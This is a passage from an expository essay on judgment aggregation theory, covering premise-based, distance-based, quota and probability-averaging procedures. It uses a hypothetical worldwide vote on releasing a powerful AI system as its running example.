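The paper's example is a meeting about whether Belgium should join a common currency. All three regions want to join, but one expects lower transaction costs, another better control of inflation, and the third lower interest rates. Each region rejects the other two reasons, so the country cannot explain its decision. During the discussion, the regions may discover that they all care more about joining than about the reason for it. One or two of them can then endorse a reason they had rejected.

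A straw vote on the AI system would show people that their majority views are inconsistent with one another. Some opponents of release might notice how many others expect the benefits to be shared, and reconsider. Other people might take the 66% opposition to release as a sign that they had been too optimistic. The outcome would depend on which arguments persuaded people, and no rule would determine it in advance.

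Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, objects that this is only bargaining. The members trade votes to get the results they want, he argues, and we need not think of the group as having a mind of its own. *Collectivizing Public Reason* interprets the same behavior as a willingness to cooperate. Moen's description is fairly encouraging for the centralization argument, because it means the members stay in control of what the group decides.

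A more serious difficulty is that the second vote may produce another contradiction. A committee can keep talking until it finds a consistent position, but eight billion people would need representatives to do this for them, or a fallback rule for when discussion fails. If the fallback were to decide the questions in a fixed order, someone would again have to choose that order.

### Disagreement about what comes first

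Premise-based voting works only if the group can agree on which questions are the premises. List and Pettit point out that people may disagree about this, because one person may treat as a premise what another treats as a conclusion. Most people might judge control and benefits first and then decide about release. But someone who was already certain that release would be reckless, and expected the benefits to be shared, could infer that people would be unable to control the system. The logic of the agenda allows both ways of reasoning.

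List and Pettit rule out some choices of premises by requiring that premises be independent of one another, so that any combination of answers is possible. For example, people could not safely treat P, Q and S (continued testing) as three premises. The answers to P and Q settle S, so majority votes on the three questions could contradict one another.

List replies that a group can choose its priorities to suit the decision. He compares three cases with the same votes. In each, three people consider three reasons, any one of which would be enough to support a conclusion. Each person accepts a different reason, so all three accept the conclusion, but each reason is rejected two to one.

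- If they are legislators deciding whether to protect a habitat, List thinks they should vote only on protection and leave their reasons out of it. The habitat gets its protection.
- If they are judges who each think the defendant committed a different crime, they should vote on the crimes. The court must be able to say what he did, and it should be especially careful not to imprison an innocent person. He goes free.
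- If they are judges who each see a different flaw in an earlier trial, they should give priority to the question of whether to repeat it, because wrongly refusing would harm the defendant. He gets a new trial.

These are sensible answers, but much depends on who decides what kind of case it is. Kornhauser and Sager wanted judges to choose the method by a "metavote". But people who already know how the other votes will go can choose the method that gives them the outcome they want. A group can reduce this problem by fixing its priorities before it knows what people think about the particular case, as constitutions and legal doctrines often do. To do this for the release of AI systems, humanity would have to agree on a standard such as "control and shared benefits" before any particular system was ready.

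### Overruling everyone

When a conclusion has three or more premises, the premise-based procedure can override even a unanimous group. The workplace case with three conditions shows how:

| | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | Give up pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Premise-based result | yes | yes | yes | yes, derived |

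All three workers lose money for a device that none of them thinks is worth buying.

This could not happen in the vote on release as long as everyone voted on both premises. Any two majorities overlap, so if P and Q both pass, at least one person accepts both and supports release. For three or more premises, Nehring shows that a group can prevent the problem by requiring a larger majority for each premise. If a conclusion needs all of *K* premises, each premise must win more than 1 − 1/*K* of the votes. With three premises, each needs more than two thirds, so fewer than a third of the members reject each premise that passes, and at least one member accepts all three. The drawback is that the group must reject a premise that exactly two thirds of its members accept, so the workers would officially deny that the danger was serious.

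No such adjustment helps with more complicated conclusions. Suppose people agree that an AI system's makers should release it if it passed at least two of four safety tests, A, B, C and D. They disagree about which tests it passed, so they vote on each test, with equal votes.

1. Suppose everyone thinks the system passed D. A third of people think it also passed A, a third think it also passed B, and a third think it also passed C. Everyone thinks it passed two tests, so everyone favors release.
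2. To agree with them, the group must accept A, B or C on the votes of only a third of the people.
3. The same argument applies to any three of the four tests. At least two tests must therefore need no more than a third of the votes. Call them A and B.
4. Now suppose that half the people think the system passed only A, and the other half think it passed only B. The group accepts both and approves release, although everyone thinks the system passed just one test and should not be released.

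Nehring proves that giving some people more votes than others does not help either, unless one person decides everything. His general theorem covers conclusions that depend on five or more premises, none of which is necessary or sufficient alone. If a group decides such premises separately and is not a dictatorship, it can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. Real standards for releasing an AI system would probably be at least this complicated, since regulators often let strength in one area make up for weakness in another.

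According to Nehring, whether it is wrong to overrule everyone depends on whose interests are at stake. He imagines two people considering an investment that will pay back ten times its cost if two unrelated events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One investor thinks the first event is 90% likely and the second 10% likely. The other thinks the reverse. Each puts the chance of success at 9%, which is too low to justify investing. But if they average their estimates for each event, they get 50% for both, which gives a 25% chance of success and makes the investment look excellent.

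If the two investors are risking their own money, Nehring thinks they should follow their unanimous judgment and decline. Telling them to invest would treat them as incapable of judging their own interests. But if they are trustees investing for a child, they have to make the best use of what they know. Their estimates of the two events contain everything they know about the investment, so their shared pessimistic conclusion is not further evidence. Nehring argues that in this case they may be right to invest.

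People voting on whether to release a powerful AI system would bear the risks themselves, but they would also be deciding for children and for people not yet born. Nehring leaves such mixed cases open. If everyone alive opposed release, that would still be a strong reason against it, since the voters' own lives would be at stake.

### Misreporting reasons to get a result

So far, everyone has voted honestly. But the premise-based procedure gives up independence, which invites strategic voting. In the vote on release, the 40% of people who accept only P can help to block release by voting against P, and the 26% who accept only Q can do the same by voting against Q. If all of them do this, P and Q each get 34% of the vote, and humanity rejects release.

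A direct vote on R would give the same result. List reports that he and Dietrich proved this in general for conclusions that require either all of their premises or at least one. If everybody cares first about the conclusion and votes accordingly, premise-based and conclusion-based voting lead to the same decision. The majority gets its way on release, but the public reasons are now false, because humanity officially holds that it cannot control the system when 74% of people believe that it can.

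Moen gives an example in which a group ends up denying something that all its members believe. A political party will support cuts in greenhouse gas emissions if it accepts three premises: that emissions cause global warming, that cuts would not harm the economy, and that cuts would not restrict people's freedom too much. All three members of the party know that emissions cause warming. But two of them oppose the cuts, one because of the economy and the other because of freedom. To make sure the party rejects the cuts, both vote against every premise, so the party officially denies that emissions cause warming.

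Changing the procedure will not entirely remove the temptation to vote falsely. List reports another theorem that he and Dietrich proved, about groups that vote on premises, a conclusion and the rule that links them. If a procedure for such a group counts everyone equally, adopts unanimous answers and always gives complete and consistent results, it will sometimes reward a false vote. Conclusion-based voting avoids the problem only because the group votes on a single question.

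People might still vote honestly if they cared about getting the reasons right. List speculates that public discussion could encourage this, because people risk their reputation if others catch them lying, and because talking to one another may make them more cooperative. Moen is more doubtful, pointing out that social pressure works only if people know what others really think, want their approval, and receive it for being honest. In his party, the two members who lied were a majority and got what they wanted, so they had little reason to disapprove of each other.

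Social pressure would be even weaker in a secret ballot of the whole world. On the other hand, Moen assumes that voters know how others will vote and can change the result. One person among billions has almost no chance of changing it, and many people might vote for what they actually think. The greater danger is an organized campaign that tells everyone who opposes release to vote "no" on everything.

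### Which procedure is more often right

The best argument for premise-based voting is that it may be more accurate. The argument relies on the Condorcet jury theorem, under which the majority of a group becomes almost certain to be right about a question as the group grows, provided that each member is more likely to be right than wrong and their mistakes are independent.

Someone who meets this standard on each premise may fail to meet it on the conclusion. List considers a person who has a 65% chance of being right about each of two unrelated premises. If both are true, the chance that she accepts both is 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%, so she is more likely than not to reject the correct conclusion. A large group of such people voting directly on the conclusion would almost always reject it.

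The difference appears even in a panel of three such people deciding whether to release an AI system. A majority of the panel has a 72% chance of being right about any one premise. The table gives each procedure's chance of leading to the right decision on release.

| The facts | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Control and shared benefits | 52% | 38% |
| Only one of the two | 80% | 87% |
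| Neither | 92% | 96% |

Voting on the premises is more accurate when release is right, and voting on the conclusion is more accurate when release is wrong. If each premise is as likely to be true as false, the overall accuracy is 76% for premise-based voting and 77% for conclusion-based voting.

Some of these right decisions are lucky. If P is true and Q is false, but the panel gets both wrong, it still correctly refuses release. *Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) distinguishes reaching the truth from reaching it for the right reasons, and proves that premise-based voting is always better for the second. In the example, a panel that votes on each premise gets both right 52% of the time, whatever the facts are. In a direct vote on the conclusion, there is only a 38% chance that at least two of the three members are right about both premises. If the reasons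 don't matter, the paper finds that premise-based voting is usually better, but that conclusion-based voting is sometimes better, as it narrowly is here.

The difference is much clearer with 101 members instead of three. Premise-based voting is then right more than 99% of the time, while conclusion-based voting stays at about 76%. Conclusion-based voting is right that often only because it refuses release almost every time, which is correct in three of the four possible situations. List compares such a procedure to a medical test that always comes back negative, which is usually right if the disease is rare but useless for finding out who is ill.

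These calculations assume that people judge each premise separately and make their mistakes independently. Billions of people who read the same news would not make independent mistakes. If most of them had been misled about control in the same way, adding more voters would not correct the error.

People may also be better at judging the conclusion than the premises. List's example is a committee that must decide whether a space shuttle is safe to launch. If something is wrong with the shuttle, each expert will probably sense it, but may not know which part is at fault. Suppose 60 of 100 experts think there is a fault, but they disagree about which of three parts is to blame, with 20 experts blaming each. Every part then passes by 80 votes to 20. Under premise-based voting, the committee declares the shuttle safe, although most of the experts correctly think it is not.

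The same could easily happen with a new AI system, since people can have good reason to think it is dangerous without agreeing on how it will fail. When release requires every condition to be met, premise-based voting approves any release that a direct vote would approve, and can also approve one that a direct vote would reject. A group that fears a wrongful release more than a wrongful refusal therefore has a reason to vote directly on release. If any one condition were enough for release, premise-based voting would be more cautious.

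## Procedures that rank neither people nor questions

Most of the procedures so far rank either people or questions. Dictatorship puts one person's judgments before everyone else's, and premise-based and sequential voting put some questions before others. A group can instead treat all its members and all its questions alike by adopting the consistent judgment set that departs least from its members' judgments. Step 4 of the centralization argument would be hard to resist if consistency always required ranking one or the other.

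### Counting changed answers

Under this *distance-based procedure*, the group considers every consistent judgment set it could adopt. For each one, it counts how many answers each member would have to change in order to agree with it, and adds up the changes. It then adopts the set with the smallest total. In symbols, let *d*(*J*, *Jᵢ*) be the number of questions on which a set *J* differs from member *i*'s set *Jᵢ*. The group adopts the consistent *J* that minimizes

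*d*(*J*, *J*₁) + *d*(*J*, *J*₂) + … + *d*(*J*, *Jₙ*).

In the vote on release, four judgment sets are consistent. The table shows how many answers people in each camp would have to change to agree with each set.

| Humanity's answers | 34% who accept P, Q and R | 40% who accept only P | 26% who accept only Q | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to P, Q and R | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.32 |
| Yes to P only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.20 |
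| Yes to Q only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.48 |
| No to all three | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.68 |

The second row has the lowest average. Humanity therefore concludes that it can control the system (P) but that the benefits will not be widely shared (Q), and it does not release the system (R).

The size of the majorities explains this result. The inconsistent majority view (yes to P and Q, no to R) would require everybody to change one answer, an average of 1.00. To make it consistent, humanity has to overturn at least one majority, and each one it overturns adds that majority's lead to the average. Q leads by 20 points, the opposition to R by 32 and P by 48, so overturning Q adds the least. *Majority rule in the absence of a majority* (Nehring and Pivato, 2013) defends the underlying principle that smaller majorities should yield to larger ones. People would have reached the same answers by voting on Q last,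 but here the votes determined which majority to overturn, so no chairperson had to choose the order.

Pigozzi (2006), in *Belief Merging and the Discursive Dilemma*, took the distance-based procedure from computer science, where researchers needed ways to combine conflicting databases or sensor readings. The procedure also closely resembles a voting rule that John Kemeny proposed in 1959, under which a group adopts the ranking that reverses the fewest of its members' pairwise preferences. When majority preferences among three options form a cycle, Kemeny's rule overrides the smallest majority. Because of the resemblance, researchers often call the distance-based procedure the Kemeny rule, and economists call it the median rule.

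There are other ways to look for the nearest consistent view, and Miller and Osherson (2009) compare four in *Methods for distance based judgment aggregation*. In one, the group adopts the consistent set closest to the majority's answers, whatever the size of the majorities. This leaves humanity with a three-way tie, since overturning any one majority is enough to restore consistency. In two others, the group looks for the smallest change in people's votes that would make the majority consistent. Humanity then gives up Q again, because defeating Q takes fewer changed votes than defeating P or carrying R. It would also give up Q under two rules that Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo (2023) describe in *SAT-based Judgment Aggregation*. In one, the group disregards the fewest people needed to leave the rest with a consistent majority. In the other, it accepts majority views from the largest to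 the smallest and skips any that contradict those it has already accepted. These rules can give different answers on larger agendas, but nearly all of them give the same answer in the vote on release.

### What the group keeps and what it gives up

The distance-based procedure works for every combination of consistent opinions, counts everyone equally and always produces complete and consistent answers. When the majority's answers are consistent, the group adopts them, because no other set of answers would require fewer changes.

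The group gives up independence. Suppose 10% of the world's people, all from the camp that accepts only Q, become convinced that humanity can control the system. They now accept all three propositions. Support for Q is still 60%, but opposition to release has fallen from 66% to 56%. The majority against release is now the smallest, so humanity overturns it. It accepts Q, which it had rejected before, and releases the system. This violates independence, because the answer on Q has changed although no one's vote on Q has. Yet it is a reasonable way to treat connected questions, because humanity had rejected Q only to avoid contradicting its other views.

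The distance-based procedure is a counterexample to step 4, because it guarantees consistency without being centralized or unresponsive. No person's vote counts more than another's, and the outcome changes when enough people change their minds. In the original vote, the average person disagrees with humanity's collective answers on 1.20 of the three questions. That average would have been 1.00 under the inconsistent majority view, so consistency adds 0.20 disagreements per person.

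Even the counting can be local. Nehring and Pivato (2018) show in *The median rule in judgement aggregation* that the median rule's result depends only on how many people accept each proposition. Each village could count its own votes on P, Q and R and publish the three totals for anyone to add up, so no central office would need to see a person's complete set of answers.

Nehring and Pivato also explain why someone might choose this rule over its rivals. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, it is the only one with three properties:

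- **Deference to majorities.** The group does not adopt a view if another consistent view would agree with more majorities, or with larger ones. This must also hold when the group considers several similar decisions together.
- **Reinforcement.** If two populations separately reach the same view, they also reach it when they vote together.
- **Continuity.** Very small shifts in opinion do not overturn a clear result.

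Reinforcement would matter to a world assembly. If each continent, voting alone, had decided against release for the same reasons, it would be hard to explain why all of them together had decided in favor.

It is less clear what it means for a group to "believe" the nearest consistent view. Nehring and Pivato distinguish compromise from consensus. If the group wants a compromise, the distance measures how much each member has to concede. If it wants the most plausible view, it should overrule smaller majorities because they are weaker evidence. The second reading suits factual questions better, but it has an uncomfortable result in the vote on release. Humanity would officially predict that the benefits will not be widely shared, even though the only direct evidence it has collected on that question is a 60% vote that they will be.

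### Ties and the wording of the ballot

Small groups often get no single answer. Pigozzi works through the case of the three judges in the encyclopedia entry *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*. Accepting everything means changing four of the judges' answers in total, and so does accepting only that there was a contract, or only that there was a breach. Rejecting everything means changing five. Three sets of answers therefore tie, and the defendant is liable under one of them but not under the other two.

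Letting the presiding judge break the tie gives one person more weight than the others, and a rule that favors the premises gives some questions priority. Only a lottery would treat all judges and all questions equally, but few defendants would want their case decided by chance. The tie arises because every majority in the case is two to one. Among billions of voters, a tie would almost never occur, because two majorities would have to be exactly the same size.

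A more serious problem for a world vote is that the result depends on how somebody lists the questions. Suppose the ballot asks about shared benefits twice, as "Will the benefits be widely shared?" and "Will most people receive some of the benefits?", and everyone treats these as the same question. Overturning Q now means overturning two majorities. Accepting everything requires an average of 1.72 changes and accepting only P requires 1.80, so humanity releases the system. Whoever writes the ballot can have as much power as the person who sets the order in a sequential vote, and the manipulation is harder to notice.

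Duplicate questions are easy to remove, but logically connected questions can overlap more subtly. Pigozzi reports an objection by Duddy and Piggins that the usual distance counts some disagreements twice. If two people both accept Q but only one accepts P, they must also disagree about "P and Q", so the procedure counts two disagreements where there is only one. Duddy and Piggins propose instead to count the smallest number of logically coherent steps from one judgment set to the other. Someone who accepts only P is then one step away from accepting all three propositions, because once she accepts Q, she must also accept "P and Q".

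This correction reverses the decision on release. Accepting everything now takes an average of 0.66 steps, while accepting only P takes 0.86. With these three questions, the new distance counts only disagreements about P and Q, so the votes on R have no effect and humanity ends up with the premise-based result. A technical choice about how to measure distance has again given premises priority over conclusions.

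The group could instead give its questions different weights. Nehring and Pivato think that weighing premises and conclusions equally would often be "quite arbitrary", and they extend their analysis to unequal weights. In the vote on release, humanity would refuse release if R counted for more than five eighths as much as each premise, and approve it if R counted for less. So a procedure that ranks no questions still depends on a decision that they are equally important, and somebody has to defend that decision.

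Equal weights can also lead a group to overrule all its members on the question they care about most. Suppose everyone agrees that an AI system is unsafe if it has at least four of twelve possible faults. Three equally large camps have each found four faults, with no overlap between camps, so everyone thinks the system is unsafe. If the group adopted one camp's list, people in the other two camps would each have to change eight answers, an average of 5.33 per person across the group. If it denied all twelve faults and declared the system safe, everyone would have to change five answers, four about the faults and one about safety. Because that requires fewer changes, the group declares the system safe. Counting the verdict on safety twice would prevent this, which is a good reason to give the final decision extra weight when a mistake would be dangerous.

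### Voting falsely, and finding the answer

Like premise-based voting, the distance-based procedure can reward false votes. In the world where 10% of people have changed their minds about control, humanity approves release, but a camp of 16% still accepts only Q and opposes release. If 5% of the population, all from this camp, falsely deny that the benefits will be shared, support for Q falls to 55%, which is again the smallest majority. Humanity then overturns that majority and refuses release, as the false voters wanted.

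The procedure can also be difficult to carry out. Each additional question doubles the number of possible combinations of answers, so fifty questions allow more than a quadrillion. Logical links rule out many of them, but finding the best of the rest may take a long search. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, determined exactly how hard the problem is in the worst case. They consider whether there is a consistent judgment set that requires at most *K* changes. This question belongs to the class NP, so a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but may not be able to find one quickly. A computer can find the smallest possible total number of changes by answering the question for relatively few values of *K*, halving the remaining range each time.

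Θ₂ᵖ is the class of problems that a computer could solve quickly with this kind of help. Endriss and colleagues prove that the distance-based procedure is complete for this class, so it is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no method can find the result quickly for every agenda. Premise-based voting is easy to compute in the usual case, where the premises settle every other question.

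Worst cases are a poor guide to ordinary ones, however. Conati and colleagues translated the problem into a form that modern logic solvers can handle and tested it on 405 collections of real ranked ballots, none of which had a candidate who beat every other. With a limit of half an hour for each collection, the program solved 95% of them, most within two seconds. On random ballots it could handle up to 80 candidates, or 3,160 connected yes-or-no questions about which of two candidates is better. Once the votes are counted, eight billion voters would be no harder to handle than a thousand, because the solver needs only the totals for each question.

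A world vote on AI would probably involve dozens of questions, not thousands, so computation is unlikely to be the main obstacle, though some agendas may have more awkward links between questions than rankings do. The public may also find the result hard to verify. Anyone could check that the announced answers are consistent and count the changes they require, but confirming that no better set exists could take another long computation, so people would have to trust whoever ran it. If speed or transparency mattered more than precision, the group could consider only judgment sets that some member holds and adopt the one closest to everybody's. This is easy to compute and gives the same answer in the vote on release.

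### Protecting the person who loses most

Even when total disagreement is small, a few people may disagree with much of the result. Pigozzi imagines three friends discussing a birthday present for an acquaintance. Two want to give her a book and take her out to dinner, and the third wants to do neither. Doing both gives the smallest total but leaves the third friend unhappy about both choices. If they chose only the book or only the dinner, each friend would be unhappy about one choice.

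Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021), in *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*, study two rules that would lead the friends to such a compromise. Under MaxHam, a group minimizes the largest number of answers any member has to change. Under MaxEq, it minimizes the difference between the largest and smallest numbers of answers members have to change. Botan and colleagues prove that these two aims can conflict, and that a group pursuing either will sometimes reject a consistent majority view. Under both rules, members can sometimes gain by voting falsely. Under MaxHam, they at least never gain by abstaining or by submitting the exact opposite of their views, but the outcome is hard to compute. Conati and colleagues' program solved only 15.5% of the real cases under this rule.

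Neither rule settles the vote on release. MaxHam leaves a three-way tie between every option except rejecting everything, because under each of the three, the people who lose most have to change two answers. MaxEq leaves all four options tied, because the gap between those who lose most and those who lose least is always two answers.

MaxHam has a deeper problem in a population of billions. It protects every individual regardless of how many others share their view, so one person counts as much as half the world. Among billions of people, every consistent combination of answers probably has at least one supporter. The person who loses most would then always be the one whose answers are furthest from the group's, so the result would depend only on the logic of the questions and would not respond to changes in opinion. In the vote on release, the result would always be a tie between accepting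 only P and accepting only Q, even if all but a handful of people favored release. To avoid this, a world assembly would have to protect groups above a certain size instead of individuals, and decide which groups count.

### Opinions that line up

Some groups can avoid these complications and vote by majority. List and Pettit describe a condition, discovered by List, under which majority voting is always consistent. A group's opinions are *unidimensionally aligned* if its members can stand in a line such that, for every proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. The dividing point and the supporters' side can change from one proposition to the next, but the order of the people must stay the same.

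List and Pettit illustrate this with five people, arranged here from left to right:

| | Person 3 | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 5 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Q | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| P and Q | no | no | no | no | no |
| Not (P and Q) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The majority accepts P, rejects Q and denies that both are true. These are the judgments of Person 2, who stands in the middle.

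List proved that this always happens when an odd number of people are aligned. Supporters and opponents of a proposition occupy opposite ends of the line, so the larger side always includes the median person. The group's judgments therefore match hers on every question, and since hers are complete and consistent, the group's are too. With an even number of people, the two in the middle may disagree and leave a tie, but this is unlikely to matter in a large population.

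The median person's judgments match the group's only because of where everyone else stands, so she is not a dictator. If enough people changed their minds, someone else would be in the middle. Majority voting remains anonymous, so nobody needs to know who she is, and it decides each question separately by the same rule. The group gives up only universal domain, because its judgments are not guaranteed to be consistent when opinions do not line up.

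The people in the vote on release are not aligned. Only the first camp accepts R, only the second rejects Q and only the third rejects P. A camp that stands alone on some question has to be at one end of the line, and three camps can't all be at an end. If the 26% who doubt that humanity can control the system also doubted that the benefits would be shared, the camps could stand in order of optimism, from those who accept everything, through those who accept only P, to those who accept nothing. The median person would then accept only P, and majorities would accept P and reject both Q and R, which is consistent.

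Alignment does not require agreement. The optimists and the pessimists in this example disagree about all three propositions, but they disagree along a single dimension, so anyone who knew a person's place on the line could predict all her answers. List and Pettit suggest that groups might encourage convergence through discussion, though whether discussion does this is an empirical question.

We can't expect eight billion people to fit one line without exception. A few exceptions do no harm, as long as each majority's lead among the people who do fit is larger than the number who don't. Humanity also doesn't have to find out in advance whether its opinions line up. The distance-based procedure would adopt the median person's judgments whenever opinions lined up, and would have to overturn a majority only when the majority views contradicted one another.

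## Whether a group needs complete and consistent judgments

Overruling a majority is necessary only if the group's judgments have to be consistent, as step 2 of the centralization argument assumes. Most of the impossibility theorems also require the judgments to be complete. Individual people manage without fully meeting either requirement. They leave questions open, think things probable without making up their minds, and mostly have a few inconsistent beliefs. Perhaps humanity could also manage without complete and consistent judgments.

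### Demanding more than a majority

A group that may leave questions open can require more support for every answer. List and Pettit report a theorem by List that if a group votes on *k* questions and accepts an answer only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support it, the accepted answers never contradict one another.

An assembly of 193 states, each with one vote, would need a threshold of 129 votes per answer to guarantee compatible answers to three questions. If three answers pass, at most 64 states reject each answer, so no more than 192 states reject one or more of them. At least one state therefore accepts all three, and since that state's views are consistent, the answers must be compatible. A threshold of 128 would be too low, because three groups of 65 opponents could include every state. With ten questions, the threshold rises to 174 votes, and any twenty states could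 keep the assembly from reaching a view on a question.

The number of questions is only a rough guide, however. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, show that the threshold depends on the size of the largest set of answers that conflict but would become compatible if any one of them were dropped. In the vote on release, that set has three answers: yes to P (control), yes to Q (shared benefits) and no to R (release). Adding a fourth question, about continued testing, creates no larger conflict, so 129 votes are still enough, whereas List's formula would require 145. If release depended on nine necessary conditions, the largest conflict would have ten answers and the assembly would need 174 votes. A safety standard with more necessary conditions therefore makes it harder for the group to reach any judgment about whether a system meets it.

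With a two-thirds threshold in the vote on release, humanity believes only that people can control the system, because 74% of them think so. It has no view on the benefits, because the majority is only 60%, or on release, because the 66% who oppose it fall just short of two-thirds.

A slightly larger majority against release would cause a different problem. Suppose 1% of people, all of whom had favored release, stop believing that the benefits will be shared. Opposition to release rises to 67% and passes. Humanity now holds that it can control the system and that the makers should not release it. Together these answers imply that the benefits will not be widely shared, which 59% of people deny. Humanity can either decline to draw that conclusion or draw it and overrule a majority after all. Dietrich and List prove that if every answer on an agenda like this one has to meet the same threshold,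 only requiring unanimity ensures that the group also accepts whatever follows from its answers.

### When having no answer is a decision

A group can leave some questions open without much harm. If humanity had already refused to release the system, it would not urgently need an official position on whether the benefits would have been shared. A panel of scientists can report that it doesn't know yet and collect more evidence. List and Pettit doubt that such cases are common. They expect that a group that could act only with broad agreement would usually be stuck in "suspended animation", which in government is called gridlock.

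A deadline makes the problem worse. Suppose the makers announce that they will release the system on 1 January unless humanity tells them not to. If 66% of the world's people oppose the release but a collective judgment requires two-thirds, humanity has no view and the release goes ahead. If the law instead forbids release without humanity's approval, the same votes block it. The default decides the outcome in both cases, so whoever chose it has more influence than any voter.

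The group can reduce this problem by using different thresholds for different answers. Dietrich and List's general condition for consistency uses the largest share of people who could oppose each answer without stopping it from passing. In every set of conflicting answers, these shares must add up to less than 100%. Humanity could therefore let a bare majority refuse release if it required three quarters of the votes to accept that people can control the system, and the same to accept that its benefits will be shared. It could require three quarters to approve release as well. In the running example, humanity then refuses release, which settles the only question on which somebody has to act. It leaves both reasons open, since even the 74% who believe in control are now too few.

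This rule still leaves gaps. Suppose 60% of people accept all three propositions, 20% accept only the one about control, and 20% accept only the one about shared benefits. Control and shared benefits each have 80% support, so humanity accepts both. Release has 60% support, which is not enough to approve it, but the 40% who oppose it are not enough to refuse it. If the default is no release, the makers must hold back a system that meets both of humanity's conditions and that most people want released. The default then conflicts with the judgments humanity has accepted. A group can avoid contradiction by leaving questions open only until it has to act on them.

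### Averaging probabilities

The vote on release allowed only yes-or-no answers. Suppose people instead report how likely they think each proposition is, and humanity adopts the average. If everyone is certain of their answers, the averages equal the vote shares, which are 0.74 for control, 0.60 for shared benefits and 0.34 for release. These figures are consistent as probabilities, even though the majority verdicts contradict each other. They describe a single view, on which there is a 34% chance that both conditions hold, a 40% chance that only control does and a 26% chance that only the benefits do.

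Averaging several coherent sets of probabilities always produces a coherent set. It also counts everyone equally, handles every combination of opinions and treats each question separately by the same rule. List and Pettit proved that no procedure for yes-or-no judgments can meet these conditions while always producing complete and consistent results.

The contradiction appears only when humanity rounds its probabilities to yes or no. If it accepts whatever is more than 50% likely, it accepts P and Q and rejects R. A single person can contradict herself in the same way, without any voting or disagreement. In the *lottery paradox*, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961, a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so it seems reasonable to believe that any given ticket will lose. Someone who believes this of every ticket must conclude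 that no ticket will win, although she knows that one will.

List's theorem about large majorities solves the same problem. A thousand statements of the form "this ticket will lose" cannot all be true, so the threshold for belief has to exceed 999 in 1,000, the probability that any given ticket will lose. A group this cautious may believe very little. According to *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs*, if a group counts everyone equally, decides each question separately and accepts whatever follows from its beliefs, it can believe only what every member is certain of, provided the questions are sufficiently connected.

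But a group doesn't have to round its probabilities in order to act. A robot that is 60% sure a bottle has fallen can weigh the benefit of lifting it against the cost of a wasted movement, without deciding whether the bottle has fallen. The officials in charge of the AI system can do the same. If there is a 34% chance that release is right, releasing the system makes sense only if a correct release would do nearly twice as much good as a mistaken one would do harm. Few people who worry about losing control of AI would accept those odds. This way, the officials no longer receive contradictory instructions, and humanity doesn't overrule a majority on any question.

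Averaging requires more precise judgments than voting. Few people could say whether they are 60% or 70% sure that humanity can control a new system. Averaging also encourages exaggeration, since someone who is 60% sure can pull the average further toward their view by claiming to be certain.

### Learning from evidence

A deeper difficulty arises when the group learns something. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) illustrate it in *Groupthink* with the board of a company, Acme, which bases its decisions on the average of its members' probabilities. Half of the board think that an anvil factory has a two-thirds chance of success and a balloon factory a one-third chance. The other half think the reverse. Everyone agrees that whether one factory succeeds has no bearing on whether the other does.

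1. A stockbroker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every member puts the chance of this at 5/9, so the bet is worth about $20,560 on average. Acme buys it.
2. The anvil factory fails, so Acme will win its bet only if the balloon factory succeeds.
3. The broker offers a second bet, which costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails. The board's average probability of failure is 1/2, so the bet looks worth $18,500. Acme buys this one too.
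4. Acme has now paid $38,000 and will receive $37,000 whatever happens to the balloons.

If the anvil factory had succeeded, the broker would have offered the opposite second bet and made the same profit. Acme would have lost money even if the broker had explained the whole plan to the board in advance, although the plan would not have worked on any single member.

Acme loses because its opinion changes in a way the evidence does not justify. The board's original averages implied that if the anvils failed, the balloons would have a 5/9 chance of success. That chance was above 1/2 because an anvil failure would suggest that the members who doubted the anvils and believed in the balloons were better judges. When the board later averages its members' updated opinions, it discards this information by giving both halves equal weight again. If it had kept to its original reasoning, it would have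 valued the second bet at about $16,400 and refused it.

Averaging before learning therefore gives a different result from averaging after learning. Russell and colleagues show that the problem extends beyond averaging. If a group decides each probability separately from the others, and the order of learning and combining makes no difference, one member must be a dictator. Independence thus leads to a dictator even when the group gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

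No stockbroker is likely to exploit this weakness to take humanity's money, but Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, points out that people may be able to manipulate such a group by delaying information. For instance, a company that held the results of a safety test could publish them before or after humanity combined its opinions, depending on which order favored release.

Geometric averaging removes the discrepancy. The group multiplies its members' probabilities for each possible state of affairs, takes the appropriate root and rescales the results so that they add up to one. It then reaches the same view whether it learns before or after combining opinions. However, a member who gives some possibility a probability of zero rules it out for everyone. If people in the vote on release are certain of their answers, at least one person rules out each possibility, and the procedure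 gives no result. For almost any claim, some of the world's eight billion people will be certain it is true, so humanity could use this method only if it barred people from reporting certainty.

Humanity could also average everyone's opinions once and then adjust that average as evidence came in. It would never contradict its earlier reasoning, but people's later changes of mind would have no effect. Hedden goes further in *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality*, arguing that a group's beliefs should depend on the group's evidence and not on its members' beliefs. This avoids the impossibility theorems, which concern ways of combining opinions. But somebody would have to judge what the evidence supported, and a body that did this for the whole world would closely resemble the centralized authority in step 4.

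### Combining beliefs with values

To act on a probability, the group also needs to know how good or bad the possible outcomes would be, and people disagree about that too. The natural method is to combine the members' beliefs into one set of probabilities and their values into one set of scores for the outcomes, then choose the option with the best expected score. This method can lead the group to reject an option that every member wants.

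Suppose a new AI system will either replace most human work or leave people working with much better tools. Half the world wants the system to replace most work and is 90% sure it will. The other half wants better tools and is 90% sure the system will provide them. Each person values the outcome they want at 1, the outcome they dread at −3, and no release at 0.

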